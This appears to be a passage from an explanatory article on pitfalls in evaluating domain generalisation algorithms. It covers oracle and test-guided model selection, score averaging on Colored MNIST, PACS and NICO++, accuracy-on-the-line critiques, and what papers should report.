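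Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't solve this problem. With only two training domains, each trial model trains on just one. In any single domain of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and nothing shows that colour's relation to the label will change. The trials therefore can't show which settings would make IRM ignore colour when it trains on both domains.

Both algorithms had the same access to the test domain, so IRM's 11.7-point lead probably means that its range of settings includes models that rely less on colour. But a developer without test data wouldn't know which settings to choose. Comparing IRM's oracle result with ERM's ordinary one would be even worse, because it would raise IRM's lead to 18.2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and to limit access to the test domain.

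A tie with ERM can also be misleading, because most algorithms in DomainBed behave like ERM under some settings, such as when the developer sets a penalty to zero. If training-domain selection favours those settings, the final comparison is effectively between two runs of ERM.

### How often the developer looks at the test

Oracle selection can also raise a developer's score when there is no real difference between settings, because accuracy varies from run to run. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data) and over three random seeds. They also measured how much accuracy improves from using test data to choose the model. The table shows their results for ERM, in percentage points.

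| Dataset | Standard deviation over epochs | Standard deviation over seeds | Gain from test-guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2.66 |
| VLCS | 0.83 | 0.58 | 3.59 |
| OfficeHome | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| NICO++ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Suppose a developer trains the same model on PACS with different seeds and reports the run with the best test accuracy. If accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.82 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 100 about 2.1. Both gains are larger than any algorithm's improvement over ERM in DomainBed, where none beat ERM's average by more than one point. On NICO++, the best of 20 runs would be only about 0.2 points above average.

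Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability of NICO++ to its low concept shift, since contradictory labelling rules in the training domains would make training less stable. But NICO++ also has more than 230,000 images, and larger training and test sets tend to reduce variation. Its advantage also doesn't hold for every method. With FACT, test-guided selection added 1.09 points on NICO++ but only 0.52 on PACS.

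Limiting how often developers see accuracy results reduces the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each result before the developer sees it, a differential privacy technique that makes reusing a validation set safer.

### How scores are averaged

ERM's 52.0% on Colored MNIST is an average across three held-out domains. It scores about 10% when the held-out domain is the one with reversed colours, so it must average about 73% on the other two. The network learned a rule that fails badly in one domain, but the overall average alone could suggest random guessing.

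Changing the training domains can reduce the gap between an algorithm's typical and worst-domain performance without changing the algorithm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes an experiment that added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Existing algorithms still did far worse in their worst domain than in their typical one when the added domain was +70%, but the gap shrank considerably when it was −80%.

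Arithmetic explains much of this. When the test domain is −90% and the extra domain is +70%, colour agrees with the label in (90 + 80 + 70)/3 = 80% of the training data, more than the 75% for shape. If the extra domain is −80% instead, colour agrees in only (90 + 80 + 20)/3 ≈ 63%, so shape is the better predictor for ERM to rely on.

Averages over datasets can be just as misleading. With oracle selection, IRM leads ERM by an average of 0.3 points over DomainBed's seven datasets. Without Colored MNIST, IRM trails by about 1.8 points, so a single synthetic dataset determines which of the two scores higher.

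### What score is attainable

Label noise in Colored MNIST limits a model that ignores colour to 75% accuracy, so IRM's score of 70.2% leaves such a model about 5 points for improvement rather than 30. This limit is harder to determine on natural datasets, because someone has to check a sample of the labels.

A human baseline can show that test images contain enough information to identify the object, but it isn't an upper limit on model accuracy. In the LAION-C experiments, the fine-tuned transformer scored well above the best person on every distortion. Human accuracy is also a poor guide to what a model can learn from the training domains, because people bring experience from elsewhere. A person who recognises a cartoon dog has usually seen other cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photorealistic images to recognise one.

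The same uncertainty applies to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's question about rotation-invariant digit features, which a neural network might not be able to express even if they exist. ERM's 98.0% on Rotated MNIST suggests that good enough features exist for angles between 0 and 75 degrees. That score doesn't show whether a network could learn to classify the remaining 2%, some of which may be illegible at any angle. They leave open how to establish an upper bound.

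A model trained on other images from the test domain is a practical reference point. On NICO++, such a model scored 89.0%, compared with 77.1% for ERM and 78.9% for the best domain generalisation method, which closed about 15% of the gap between ERM and the reference model. The same kind of network can reach 89.0% with the right data, but this result does not show how close it could get without images from the test domain. A better network could also exceed 89.0%.

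Zhang and colleagues derive a theoretical limit as well. If ε_train and ε_test are a model's errors on the training and test domains, then

ε_test ≥ M_cpt − M_cov − ε_train,

where M_cpt is the larger of the two concept-shift values. Their estimates for PACS give 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212, so a model with no training error should have a test accuracy of at most 78.8%. Yet ERM scored 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed. For this to be consistent with the bound, its error on the training domains would have to be about 7%.

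Zhang and colleagues probably overestimate concept shift, because they approximate each domain's labelling rule with a model trained on that domain. If a model trained on photographs mistakes a sketched dog for a horse, they count the error as a change in the labelling rule, although the correct label is still "dog". Estimates made this way don't give a reliable ceiling, even if the theorem is sound.

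### Whether the test can detect reliance on spurious features

Researchers often use domain generalisation benchmarks to test whether an algorithm avoids spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks can't test this. If spurious features hurt accuracy under the shift, a model that exploited them would have high standard accuracy and low shifted accuracy. On many benchmarks, however, shifted accuracy rises with standard accuracy, a pattern Miller and colleagues call accuracy on the line. ERM also often does best on these benchmarks.

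Suppose that in a dataset of coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training, and shape agrees with it 75% of the time in every domain. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test domain, a model that relies on colour scores 80% there, five points lower than in training, but still beats a model that relies on shape, which scores 75%. The test then gives the higher score to the model with the fault it was supposed to detect. The shape model scores higher only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time in the test domain.

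*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* gives general necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. When they hold, the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, known as accuracy on the line, disappears. Such a correlation is therefore evidence that a benchmark is misspecified for this purpose. Its absence does not show that a benchmark is well specified, since scores can also scatter for other reasons, such as unstable training.

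Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, which helped to fund the work. The article gives a medical example of the kind of failure that such datasets can miss. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

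In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy can result from averaging over very different test images. They are responding to the view that these benchmarks are accurate and that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Using a search method called OODSelect, they found subsets on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. On some benchmarks, they found such subsets containing more than half of the shifted test set.

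For example, suppose model A has higher standard accuracy than model B. On 60% of the shifted images, A's accuracy is 46% and B's is 50%. On the other 40%, A's is 90% and B's is 70%. A's overall shifted accuracy is then 63.6%, compared with 58% for B, although A does worse on most of the shifted images.

A search for subsets with a negative correlation may find some by chance. The result is more convincing if the images in a subset have something recognisable in common and the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the subsets only show where models fail and can't be used to estimate how often such images will appear in use.

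The word "misspecified" is also open to objection. An ecologist who wants to know how a classifier will perform at new cameras needs a representative sample of cameras, whether or not the scores fall on a line. A benchmark whose scores do fall on a line is unsuitable only for showing that an algorithm avoids spurious features. Researchers who kept only benchmarks without a line, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend for testing domain generalisation, could exaggerate how often ERM fails in practice.

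Measuring a correlation shift between two datasets isn't enough to tell whether models that do better on one will also do better on the other. Ye and colleagues estimated a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, yet Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracies on the two fall almost perfectly on a line. Some relations between features and labels have apparently changed, but not enough for models with higher ImageNet accuracy to do worse on ImageNetV2.

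### What a paper should report

Published accuracies for ERM on Colored MNIST include 10.0%, 17.1%, 29.9%, 52.0% and 58.5%. All can be correct because the experiments differ in their test domains, networks and selection methods. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 94.7% in Ye and colleagues' comparison but 65.2% in Gao and colleagues' experiments without augmentation. Ye and colleagues used augmentation and a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain much of the difference.

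Some benchmarks now fix many of these choices for everyone. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), for instance, compares nine methods that combine several types of input, with the same networks, data splits, hyperparameters and model selection. Where a benchmark leaves the choices open, a paper should report at least the following:

- Augmentations: every operation and its strength, whether the baseline received the same ones, and whether knowledge of the test influenced the choice.
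- Pretraining data: the dataset behind the starting weights, whether training on it used labels (which Yu and colleagues advise against), and any known overlap with the test in content or style.
- Selection method: how the developer chose hyperparameters and checkpoints for each dataset, and whether the baseline had the same number of trials.
- Number of test queries: how many times anyone used test accuracy to make a decision, including for abandoned versions of the method, and how many random seeds the reported average covers.
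- Held-out transformations or domains: which ones the developer used in neither training nor tuning, whether any examples appear in both training and test domains, and the accuracy on each test domain separately.
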